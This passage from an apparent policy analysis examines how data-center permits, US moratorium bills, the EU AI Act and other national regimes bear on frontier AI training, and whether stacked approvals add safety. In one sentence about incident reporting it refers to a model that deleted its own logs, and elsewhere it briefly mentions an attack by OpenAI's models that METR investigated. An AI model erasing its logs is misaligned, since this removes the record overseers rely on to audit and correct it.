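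According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed connections. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on 10 December, and the utility commission will discuss them on 17 December. A developer in Texas can therefore get an air permit and still have no date for grid power. SpaceX already has an air permit for a planned $24 billion data center at Starbase, its company town, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, which cites Politico.

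Texas Governor Abbott lost his November reelection race to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium on data centers until the legislature passes stricter rules. New York began a year-long statewide halt in July, and in September the county board in Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to the trade publication DCD.

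### What voters decided in November

Voters supported limits on data centers in 40 of the 41 local measures on the ballot on 3 November 2026. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) compiled that count across ten states after officials had counted every measure. Landes's lower figure of 33 matches an early tally in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, published the morning after the election, when limits were also ahead in six more measures.

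Other totals differ because trackers include different measures. Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that records American elections, counted at least 50 measures in all of 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026* that 47 had results by 4 November, and 46 of those went in favor of limits. The only exception in both counts was the town of Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large industrial projects.

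The measures vary widely. Voters in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, banned data centers outright with more than three quarters of the vote. A Kansas measure bans for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Other measures last 180 days. The most common measure, especially in the Midwest, is a cap on electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts.

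A 25-megawatt cap would still allow frontier training. A site of that size could hold about 18,000 H100s, the chips assumed earlier, and complete 10^26 operations in a little over five months. Newer chips would need less time. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their giant ones face delays.

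So far, local bans have had little effect on construction. The same article reports more than 300 bans nationwide but only three delayed projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 gigawatts that developers expect to bring online by 2027. This is partly because state law often protects companies that already hold their approvals, so a new ban mainly affects later projects. The count also excludes companies that expected a ban and never applied. The effect could therefore be much larger by 2030, but nobody can measure that yet.

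### A national freeze, and a promise to leave zoning alone

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would instead override local approval, by blocking data centers that a county wants. Senator Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is its House sponsor. If it became law, it would immediately ban building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the United States. The definition covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need.

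The bill would give communities the veto its supporters often describe, but only later and indirectly. The freeze would end once Congress had passed other laws meeting a list of conditions and expressly declared the freeze over. One condition is that affected communities be "empowered to approve or reject" any data center built afterwards. Another is that the federal government review and approve AI products before release. The bill doesn't specify how a community would decide or who would count as affected. For Colossus 2, the affected community might be Memphis, Southaven or both.

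AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues for a temporary national pause so that states and towns have time to write rules before developers arrive. That is a reasonable response to the speed of the Texas queue. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replies that a moratorium would limit internet capacity. The objection has some merit, because the 20-megawatt test could cover facilities that do little or no AI work. When Sanders introduced the bill, the Associated Press thought it was unlikely to pass either chamber.

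The White House took a different position in the same month. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it asks Congress to override burdensome state AI laws but to spare state zoning laws that determine where AI infrastructure goes. It adds that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development." These requests conflict if a state uses zoning to influence AI development, for example by refusing every site large enough for a frontier training run.

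Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) notes that the framework contains no proposed statutory text and leaves conflicts like this one unresolved. The firm rated the framework's chances of near-term adoption as remote.

Congress dealt with a similar conflict in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which left decisions about cell towers to local governments but barred them from refusing a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if those emissions met federal limits. A local government that refuses a tower has to give its reasons in writing and support them with substantial evidence. Congress could treat data centers the same way, leaving counties free to refuse one over noise or water but not over the models its owner trains. Courts would then have to decide when a complaint about noise was really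 about AI, as they have had to decide when complaints about towers were really about radiation.

### Can zoning control what a company trains?

A county that openly refused a data center because a model trained there might be dangerous would have a weak legal case. State law generally requires zoning decisions to be based on how a use of land affects the community, and a model's dangers don't depend on where the company trained it. California and Illinois also limit local rules on frontier AI risk. A judge reviewing the refusal would look for evidence in the county's record, and county planners are unlikely to have any evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet.

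The same county could probably get the same result by capping power demand. Electricity is a legitimate local concern, and courts are reluctant to search for hidden motives, as the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in Virginia Uranium v. Warren suggests. A ballot measure is even safer because voters don't have to give a reason. In practice, local governments can lawfully slow AI development as long as they regulate something other than AI, such as electricity use.

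There is an argument for siting officials using their authority to block frontier training. They are the only ones in the United States who can keep a training run from starting, and someone who thinks frontier training is reckless may prefer an imprecise tool to none. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the construction freeze as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI." If enough places refused data centers, power would become scarcer and every developer would have to train less or pay more.

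A local permit is poorly suited to regulating AI training because it applies to the building. A data center approved in 2027 might be used to train dozens of models over the next decade, and the county can't reconsider its approval each time. Refusing a permit has the same effect on a careful developer, a careless one and a company that only wants to store hospital records.

Even under a nationwide freeze, a great deal of training could continue at existing sites. Sanders's bill, for example, would stop xAI from expanding its Colossus 2 site but not from using it. Musk says the site will have about 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. If each sustained 10^15 operations per second, a plausible rate for that generation, and they all worked on one run, they could complete 10^26 operations in about a day.

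Siting records could still help a safety regulator. Frontier training needs a lot of power, and the people who approve grid connections know where that power is going. Texas already asks each data center how much power it expects to use and who its controlling owners are. If the state shared this information with an agency that can evaluate models, the agency would know which companies to question before a training run began, and the county could continue to make decisions about noise and water.

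## Does approval in one country count in another?

The EU, China and South Korea each apply their own rules to frontier models offered to people within their borders, and none of them accepts another country's approval, audit or safety framework in place of its own. The UK has no frontier AI law, so a foreign approval has nothing to satisfy there. A developer selling in several countries can usually comply with every set of rules, though this takes extra work. Occasionally it can't, because one government orders what another forbids.

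### Why a sale brings in a second government

The EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, regardless of where they are based or where they trained it (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's copy of the current text). General-purpose models, which include frontier models, can do many different tasks. Giving a model away in the course of business also counts as placing it on the market.

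European judges have long accepted this kind of reach in competition law. They ask whether a company carried out its conduct in the EU, or whether it has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects there. The General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), an order in a dispute over foreign subsidies, explains that if the law depended on where companies made their plans, they could escape it by planning somewhere else.

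The place of training matters more for enforcement. A government can regulate the effects that foreign conduct has at home, but international law doesn't let it send inspectors into another country without that country's consent. If the hypothetical developer with the 200-megawatt site trained its model in Nevada, European officials would need US consent to enter the building. They could still ask for access to the model, fine the company if it refused, and keep the model out of Europe. A fine would be hard to collect from a company with no European assets, so the threat of losing European sales gives officials more leverage.

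Foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU before they offer a model there, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The representative keeps copies of the developer's documents and deals with regulators.

A developer can avoid the act by staying out of the European market, but using a model internally in the EU may be enough to bring it under the act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but not those with "systemic risk," the act's category for the most capable models. If the developer's engineers in Dublin used an unreleased frontier model to write code, the Commission could argue that the company had already put it into service in the EU.

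### The EU's duties for the largest models

Under the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the act presumes this of any model above the 10^25 threshold. The developer of such a model can argue that the model is an exception, but has to prove it.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of knowing that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate total compute before the main training run. If the hypothetical developer settles on a plan for 10^26 operations on 1 February 2027 and starts the run on 1 March, its notification is due by 15 February, two weeks before training starts. It doesn't have to wait for a reply before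 starting the run.

That deadline is hard to reconcile with another part of the act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could argue that it has no obligations under the act until its first European sale. This seems weak, because a duty that begins when a developer knows its model *will* pass the threshold would achieve little if it applied only after release. The argument would be stronger for a company that hadn't decided whether to sell in Europe.

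Article 55 contains the main safety duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from its development;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The duty to protect infrastructure applies to the data center in Nevada, so the developer has to meet a European security standard there, even though only American officials have approved the building.

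The EU AI Act also covers a broader range of risks than the American state laws. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. CSIS points out that this includes large-scale manipulation, which the American laws leave out. A developer could start from its California safety framework but would have to add to it.

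The incident rules also differ. The EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the act, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights. The American state laws don't require a report for theft alone. Conversely, the developer of the model that deleted its own logs in March 2027 would have to report the incident to New York but might not have to report it to the EU, because the act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to.

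### What can the Commission do?

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical talks with developers as its first choice. If talks aren't enough, it can demand information, evaluate the model, require the developer to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $60 million for the hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue.

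Evaluators can get access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model from going on sale if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the act. Otherwise, a developer that has met its duties can start selling without anyone's permission. The Commission can still investigate the model a year later, because its silence doesn't count as approval.

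### What does signing the Code of Practice secure?

The Commission published the Code in July 2025 and says that most of the relevant developers have signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model before releasing it in Europe, and in many cases to bring in outside evaluators.

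Signing gives a developer a recognized way to show that it complies. A developer that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate, and the Commission then assesses them.

Signing the Code doesn't prove that a developer complies with the law. Under *Article 55*, a developer is legally presumed to comply only if it meets European harmonised technical standards, and none existed for frontier models in early 2026. The Commission can still question a signatory, evaluate its models and fine it, although it must consider the company's commitments under the Code when setting the amount.

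The signature also has no legal effect in the United States. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. A signatory could describe its European commitments there, but it would still have to publish the California framework.

### Can a member state add its own rules?

On model safety, the AI Act works more like ceiling preemption than floor preemption. It applies directly in all 27 member states. According to its first recital, part of the explanatory introduction, member states can't restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorizes them to. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Germany therefore almost certainly couldn't demand a second safety framework before a model went on sale there.

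Under the act, member states can still give workers more protection when employers use AI, and they keep their powers over national security. The EU's treaties also let a country ask the Commission to approve a stricter rule, but only on narrow grounds.

It is less clear whether France could require a license to train a frontier model on French soil, and no court has decided the question. France could argue that the act excludes development before release and so leaves it to national law. A developer could reply that the recital explicitly mentions development, and that the act already makes developers address risks from it. France has a reasonable case because a recital can't override the act's articles, but the developer could also rely on the EU's rules on free movement of services.

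Siting permits remain national or local, as in the United States. The Netherlands, for example, generally bars data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and draw at least 70 megawatts, except at two locations in the north. A developer that had notified the European Commission of its training run would still have to build at one of those two locations or choose a smaller site.

### China, South Korea and the UK

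China comes closest to requiring a license for release. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people has to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. As part of the filing process, officials test the service and can hold it back. A 2024 technical standard called for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse to answer. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so an American test for biological weapons risk would not give the regulators the information they need.

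The measures exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they don't require permission to train. They do apply to foreign services, and the authorities can have noncompliant ones blocked. Under the 2024 standard, companies that built on someone else's model were to use one that had completed the filing. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use his company's technology for AI features on iPhones in China, though Apple relied on its own models and OpenAI's elsewhere.

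South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. A developer whose model reaches 10^26 operations and meets further tests for technical advancement and risk must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The developer doesn't need permission before training or release. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is far less than the Korean market is worth to a frontier developer. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

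The UK has no statute on frontier models. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful ones, but it has relied on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute. British data protection and consumer law apply to a finished product. The Chinese and Korean rules described here date from early 2026 or before, and may have been amended since, because both governments revise their AI rules often.

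| Regime | Before training | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notification, if the developer knows the model will pass 10^25 operations | Risk assessment; signatories also send a report to the AI Office | Incident reports, evaluations, fines and withdrawal |
| China | Nothing under the 2023 measures | Security assessment and filing for many public services | Orders to correct a service; blocking of foreign services |
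| South Korea | No permission needed | No permission needed, but risk duties apply to models that meet the tests | Investigations, corrective orders and small fines |
| UK | Nothing specific to AI models | Voluntary testing | General law, such as data protection |

### Would any of them accept a foreign approval?

None of these regimes accepts a foreign approval from a frontier developer in place of meeting its own requirements. The AI Act lets foreign testing bodies assess "high-risk" systems, such as some medical software, if their country has an agreement with the EU, but this doesn't apply to the duties for general-purpose models. Korea accepts compliance with certain other laws in place of some of its duties on high-impact AI, but only Korean laws qualify. The American equivalence clauses likewise cover federal standards, not foreign ones.

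California, New York and the EU don't approve frontier models, so a developer that complies with their laws has no approval for another government to recognize. Even where a foreign body has tested a model, the result doesn't bind other governments. For example, the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test it.

A developer can still reuse the evidence. It could give the Commission a report from the British institute, and a good report might save the Commission from repeating the tests, though the Commission could ask for more. A developer could not count on anything stronger unless regulators agreed to mutual recognition.

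### Extra work and real conflict

Most overlap between countries is duplication. Two governments' laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. For example, a developer that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours and to Brussels within five days can comply with both by sending the two reports on the first day.

Some apparent conflicts have a practical solution. The US review framework reportedly requires detailed logs of who uses a model during review, while the Commission can require a developer to stop logging the work of Commission evaluators. The developer could probably satisfy both by giving the Commission a separate copy of the model.

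The June 2026 export directive to Anthropic could have conflicted with EU law, because it restricted foreign nationals' access and the Commission's evaluators would mostly have been foreign nationals. If the Commission had demanded access on a short deadline, Anthropic might have had to choose between an EU fine and a breach of US export law. Commerce withdrew the controls about a month before the Commission's powers began, so the conflict didn't arise.

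### Nuctech and the Chinese servers

The closest real case is the European Commission's April 2024 inspection of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of airport scanners and other security equipment. The Commission suspected that foreign subsidies had given the company an unfair advantage. Inspectors went to its Dutch and Polish offices and asked for several employees' mailboxes. Nuctech said that the emails were on its parent's servers in China and that handing them over could break Chinese law, including a state secrets law with prison terms of up to seven years.

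The president of the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, refused to suspend the Commission's decision. He wrote that companies that choose to do business in the EU can't, in principle, rely on another country's rules to resist EU law. He also found that Nuctech hadn't shown that any of the mailboxes contained state secrets, or that it had asked Chinese authorities for permission and been refused. Nuctech appealed and lost (Reuters, *Chinese security firm Nuctech loses appeal against EU inspection*).

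Those decisions concerned only whether to suspend the inspection. VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), a note by Nuctech's own lawyers, says that the court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. It put the number of mailboxes at 21 and identified as open questions whether emails archived in China are "accessible" to the European subsidiaries and whether the requests comply with international law. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* describes the law on both questions as still developing.

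On 15 May, a month after the hearing, China's justice ministry created an actual conflict by issuing a notice that declared the Commission's requests improper and forbade any organization or individual to carry them out. Mei (2026), a law student, argues in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* that Nuctech now has to break either EU or Chinese law unless China grants it an exemption. Some legal systems excuse a company for breaking the law if a foreign government compelled it to, but Mei finds no such defense in EU law.

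### A test result that Washington has classified

The hypothetical developer could face a similar problem with the United States. In April 2027 it volunteers its finished model for federal review. The NSA finds that the model can disable a type of control system used in power grids, and classifies its report. A few of the developer's employees with security clearances read the report. The developer fixes the problem and starts selling the model in Europe in June. In September the Commission asks for the results of every cyber test anyone has run on the model.

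US law forbids the developer to hand over the NSA's report without permission. Disclosing it could be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, even if a European official promised to keep it secret. But the government can ordinarily classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The tests the developer ran in February therefore still belong to the developer, unless it ran them for the government.

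The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request any information it needs to check whether a developer complies, with no exception for foreign secrecy law. The act requires the Commission to keep what it receives confidential, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* sets out, but that doesn't make the disclosure lawful in the United States. The act's national security exclusion doesn't resolve this conflict either, because it covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or security purposes. The EU's treaties allow a member state to withhold information that would harm its essential security interests, but don't give American companies that right.

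The developer would probably respond in this order.

1. It would give the Commission its own test results, after checking with the NSA that none of them were classified.
2. It would ask the NSA for permission to share the report or an unclassified summary. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007, so the agency could send the report directly to the Commission. The agreement doesn't require it to.
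3. If the NSA refused, it would tell the Commission that it was withholding something and why, provided it could lawfully say that much.
4. It would offer the Commission access to the model, so that European evaluators could run their own tests.

The offer of access could settle the matter in practice. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model when the information a company has provided isn't enough. The Commission wants to know whether the model is dangerous, and its evaluators might find out without reading the American report. But they might also miss the problem, since the NSA probably knows more than they do about attacks on power grids.

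Nobody knows whether a court would uphold a Commission fine against the developer for withholding the report. The Commission would cite the Nuctech order and argue that the developer chose to sell in Europe. The developer would have a better defense than Nuctech did, because it could show that the secret existed and that the US government had refused its request for permission. The order also left a little room for this defense by saying "in principle" and by considering how a court might weigh foreign legal risks in an exceptional case. The act allows a fine only if the developer withheld the report intentionally or negligently. The developer could argue that it did neither, though it plainly would have meant to withhold the report.

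Secrecy could cause another problem even if no one requests the report. The employees who prepare the company's European risk assessment may not have security clearances, so they could describe the model as safer than their cleared colleagues know it to be. The Commission can fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. The cleared employees couldn't correct the assessment without hinting at the classified result, so the company would have to strengthen its safeguards until the description was true.

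## Do stacked approvals add safety or only delay?

Stacked approvals add safety when several reviewers look for the same danger in different ways. Most of a frontier developer's approvals don't work this way. The county, the air agency and the export office each check something different, and none of them would notice a dangerous model. More approvals of this kind protect more interests, but they also take time and give more officials the power to stop a project.

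### Reviewers as backups

The case for overlapping regulators comes from engineering. The political scientist Martin Landau was once on an airliner that made an emergency landing because of a rudder problem. The pilot compensated for it with other features of the aircraft, which Landau called "a very redundant system." In 1969 he defended the same kind of duplication in government, where critics usually saw it as waste.

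*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) gives the example of an offshore oil rig. If the agency in charge of drilling enforces its safety rules laxly, a Coast Guard inspection might still find a fault. An industry that wants to capture its regulators also has to win over two agencies instead of one.

Uncertainty about which rules work is another reason for overlap. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Underappreciated Dilemmas of Overlapping Financial Regulations* (2018) compares the problem to that of an investor who spreads money across several bets because any one might fail. The argument is about finance, but it also suits AI safety, where nobody yet knows which tests predict harm.

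Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer misses 30 percent of dangerous training runs. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, only 2.7 percent of dangerous runs get past all of them (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if all three rely on a report from the same evaluator and so miss the same runs, 30 percent get through, just as with one reviewer.

### Backups that fail together

Engineers have often wrongly assumed that redundant parts would fail independently. A Boeing 747 could fly fairly safely on one of its four engines, but in June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash had clogged every engine at once (Downer 2009, *When Failure is an Option*). The crew restarted the engines after the plane sank out of the ash cloud.

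On its first flight in 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 carried a backup guidance computer identical to the main one. The main computer shut down when its software produced a number too large for it to handle. The backup had already failed for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. Downer objects to multiplying the failure rates of parts as if they had nothing in common, not to backups themselves.

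AI evaluators might use the same public tests, hire from the same few research groups or depend on the developer for access. When METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's models, for example, it used computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family. A second evaluator that worked the same way might repeat any mistakes METR made.

Most of the benefit of extra reviewers can disappear even when their errors are only partly dependent. Suppose that 20 percent of dangerous runs have a flaw no current test can find, and that the reviewers err independently on the rest. Each reviewer still misses 30 percent overall, but three together miss 20.2 percent. Even a hundred reviewers couldn't get below 20 percent, so a new kind of test would be a better use of money than a fourth reviewer.

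Unlike engines, reviewers know when they have a backup, and this can change how they behave. In *Designing Agencies*, a survey of research on how legislatures structure agencies, Gersen (2011) explains that officials who share responsibility may each put in less effort. If three reviewers each relaxed and missed 70 percent of dangerous runs instead of 30 percent, all three together would miss 34.3 percent, more than one careful reviewer would miss alone. Competition can instead increase effort. Gersen describes a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which the threat of termination makes overlapping agencies work harder.

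All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Reviewers | Dangerous runs that get through |
|---|---|
| One safety reviewer that misses 30% | 30% |
| Three that each miss 30%, with independent errors | 2.7% |
| Three that each miss 30%, including the same undetectable 20% | 20.2% |
| Three that each miss 30% and rely on the same evaluator | 30% |
| Three that each relax and miss 70%, with independent errors | 34.3% |
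| One safety reviewer that misses 30%, an air agency and a zoning board | 30% |

Most of the approvals a data center needs fall in the last row. The air agency and the zoning board guard against other harms, so neither is a backup for the safety reviewer.

Three safety reviews might each check for a different danger. One might test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, another whether it can attack a power grid, and a third whether thieves could steal its weights. Together they would cover more dangers than one review could, but they would not back one another up, because only one would check for each danger.

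### Reviewers as vetoes

When each reviewer has a veto, any one of them can stop a project. Extra reviewers therefore don't work like backup engines on an airplane, where any one engine can keep the plane flying. Each added reviewer is another chance to stop a dangerous project, but also another chance to refuse a safe one by mistake.

*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended Landau's work to cover both kinds of mistake. NASA could launch a shuttle that it should have kept on the ground, as it did in January 1986, or ground one that was safe to fly. The three independent reviewers can make the same two mistakes. Together they miss only 2.7 percent of dangerous runs, but if each wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe runs, they also block 27.1 percent of the safe ones.

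Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, modeled an anticommons, a resource from which several people each have the right to exclude others. Too few people use the resource because they need everyone's permission. A common pasture has the opposite problem, since it is overgrazed because everybody may use it and nobody may close it.

Their example is a parking lot beside a village. If parking is free, so many cars crowd in that the lot is no better than one a mile away. A single owner would charge a price that keeps it from filling up. But suppose one person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and every driver needs both.

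In a numerical example of the model, 120 cars would come if parking were free, and each dollar added to the price would reduce that number by ten.

- A single owner charges $6, and 60 cars park. The owner collects $360.
- Two permit sellers each charge $4, so a driver pays $8. Only 40 cars park, and the sellers collect $320 between them.
- Five sellers each charge $2, so a driver pays $10. Only 20 cars park, and the five collect $200.

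With two sellers, each would do best by subtracting the other's price from the $12 maximum and charging half of what remains. If the red permit costs $4, $8 remains, so the best price for the green permit is $4, and the same reasoning applies to the red seller. Both would earn more if they cut their prices together, but each ignores the sales that the other loses because of its price. With *n* sellers, the number of cars is 120 divided by *n* + 1, so it falls toward zero as the number of sellers grows.

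Buchanan had come across a similar case in Sardinia, where an investor wanted to build a resort with a beach and a hunting preserve. The tourist board, a hotel and restaurant agency and the wildlife protection agency could each refuse permission. But Buchanan and Yoon admit that officials, unlike permit sellers, may not be trying to make money, and that the law may let them refuse only for good cause. Refusals have also stopped some projects that would have done more harm than good.

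The model still describes how conditions on a permit can pile up. A county might ask a data center for a sound wall, the air agency for cleaner turbines and the utility for a large deposit. Each request might be affordable alone, but no official has the job of adding them up. Officials may also be harder to satisfy than permit sellers, since Buchanan and Yoon point out that someone who sincerely opposes a project may not accept any compensation.

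### How often would five approvals all succeed?

If a project needs five approvals and has a 90 percent chance of getting each, its chance of getting all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. This illustration assumes that the decisions are independent. The share of projects getting all five would be 90 percent if the same badly planned projects were refused every approval, and only 50 percent if no project were refused more than one.

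Some of the refusals may be correct, and a company can often revise its application or go to another county, so the 59 percent also doesn't mean that four good projects in ten are lost. Counting the worthwhile projects that nobody builds anywhere would measure the damage better, but that is very hard because companies don't announce the sites they never applied for.

The total delay depends on whether the reviews overlap as well as on how many there are. Suppose five reviews take 3, 6, 9, 12 and 18 months. They take 48 months if done one after another, but 18, the length of the longest, if they all start on the same day. Real projects fall in between. If the 18-month review needed the results of the 6-month one, for example, the total would be 24 months.

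Applying for everything at once means paying for some pointless applications. With the same 90 percent chance of each approval, a company that applies for one at a time and stops at its first refusal files 4.1 applications on average instead of five. That saves less than one application fee on average and risks losing 30 months, so a data center developer would almost always apply for everything together if the agencies let it.

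Starting all the reviews at once doesn't guarantee that they will finish on time. If five reviews each have an independent 80 percent chance of finishing on time, there is only a 33 percent chance that all five will.

Whether a long wait is bad depends partly on how people use it. A month's wait before release can give power companies time to patch weaknesses that a new model would find. An eighteen-month wait for a grid connection has no similar benefit, because there is no model to examine yet.

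### What have studies of permitting measured?

Studies of permitting in other industries show long delays, but with many causes besides the number of agencies. *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines* (White House Council on Environmental Quality, 2020) covers 1,276 federal environmental impact statements, the most thorough kind of federal environmental review, finished between 2010 and 2018. They took an average of 4.5 years from the first formal notice to the decision, with a median of 3.5. A quarter took less than 2.2 years, and a quarter took more than 6. Because the council timed a single process, its figures can't show how much of that time was spent waiting for other agencies.

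In *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022) analyzed about 41,000 Forest Service decisions from 2004 to 2020 and found that less rigorous reviews often weren't faster. Tight budgets, staff turnover, late information from applicants and the need to comply with other laws all delayed decisions, but only the last has much to do with stacked approvals.

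The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar conclusion about mines. Its *Hardrock Mining* (2016) covered 68 mine plans that two federal agencies approved over five years. Approval took about two years on average but ranged from one month to more than eleven years. The officials interviewed most often complained about poor information from mining companies and a shortage of staff and money. Officials have a reason to blame applicants and budgets, so their answers are weaker evidence than the approval times.

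The closest thing to a test of one extra approval comes from apartment buildings in Los Angeles. Some projects could go ahead by right if they met the city's written standards, while others also needed approval at officials' discretion. *Does Discretion Delay Development?* (Manville, Monkkonen and colleagues, 2023) found that by-right projects got permits 28 percent faster, after allowing for differences between projects and neighborhoods. Developers weren't assigned to a route at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences the data didn't record. The study is still decent evidence that a discretionary approval takes longer than a check against written standards.

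None of these four studies measured whether the extra review prevented any harm, so they can support a claim that approvals are slow but not a claim that approvals are useless.

The evidence on AI is much thinner because no government is known to have required a license to train a frontier model. As a result, nobody has a record of how long such reviews take, how often regulators refuse a license, or how many dangerous runs they miss. The 30 percent in the calculations above could be far too high or far too low. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, but one emergency is weak evidence of how long a routine review would take.

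The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws in general would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

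Even if those assumptions are right, the estimate isn't about approvals for training. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but only three states have frontier safety laws, and none of those laws requires a license to train.

### Runs that fall between the rules

Even with many regulators, some activities can go unregulated. Freeman and Rossi note that five federal agencies shared the regulation of American finance before the 2008 crisis, yet some nonbank institutions escaped regulation altogether. Gersen calls this kind of gap "underlap." A developer could find gaps in frontier AI rules by splitting a training run between sites, training abroad or keeping a model small.

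Splitting a training run across several sites mostly defeats siting rules. Suppose the hypothetical company replaced its 200-megawatt data center with eight 25-megawatt ones in different counties. Each would fit under the most common local cap on power. If the company's turbines polluted at the rate the NAACP estimated for xAI's, each small site could emit about 86 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, compared with nearly 700 for the single large site. The stricter federal review starts at 250 tons. Air regulators count neighboring plants with the same owner as one, but usually not plants many miles apart.

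Together, the eight sites would emit as much as the large one and hold as many chips. They would train more slowly, because distant chips take longer to exchange results. If that wasted a fifth of the computing power, the run would take about 26 days instead of 21. Google has said it trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers.

The split wouldn't exempt the company from California's or New York's safety laws, which count a model's computing operations wherever the chips are. It also wouldn't get a Chinese company around BIS's limit on rentals.

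A company that trains abroad needs foreign siting approvals instead of American ones. To avoid the safety rules as well on a training run of 10^26 operations, it would have to train in a country with no frontier law and stay out of the markets that have one. That would be a strange choice for a company that sells chatbots, but it would suit an investment fund that wanted a powerful model only for its own use.

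The easiest gap to use is below the thresholds. A company could rent 18,000 H100s in an existing American data center and run them for about two weeks, for a total of 9 × 10^24 operations. The building already has its permits, the chips never leave the country, and the total is below every threshold in the state laws and the threshold for the EU's stricter tier. The company would not have to notify anyone responsible for catastrophic risk before starting the run. If it later sold the model in Europe, it would have only the EU's lighter duties, unless the Commission moved the model into the stricter tier.

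Training runs below the thresholds could still produce dangerous models, because training methods keep improving. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2027 would then take less than 10^25 by the middle of 2031. The thresholds would still cover the most capable models of 2031, which would presumably be much larger, but they would miss a new model with the same abilities as the one that caused concern in 2027.

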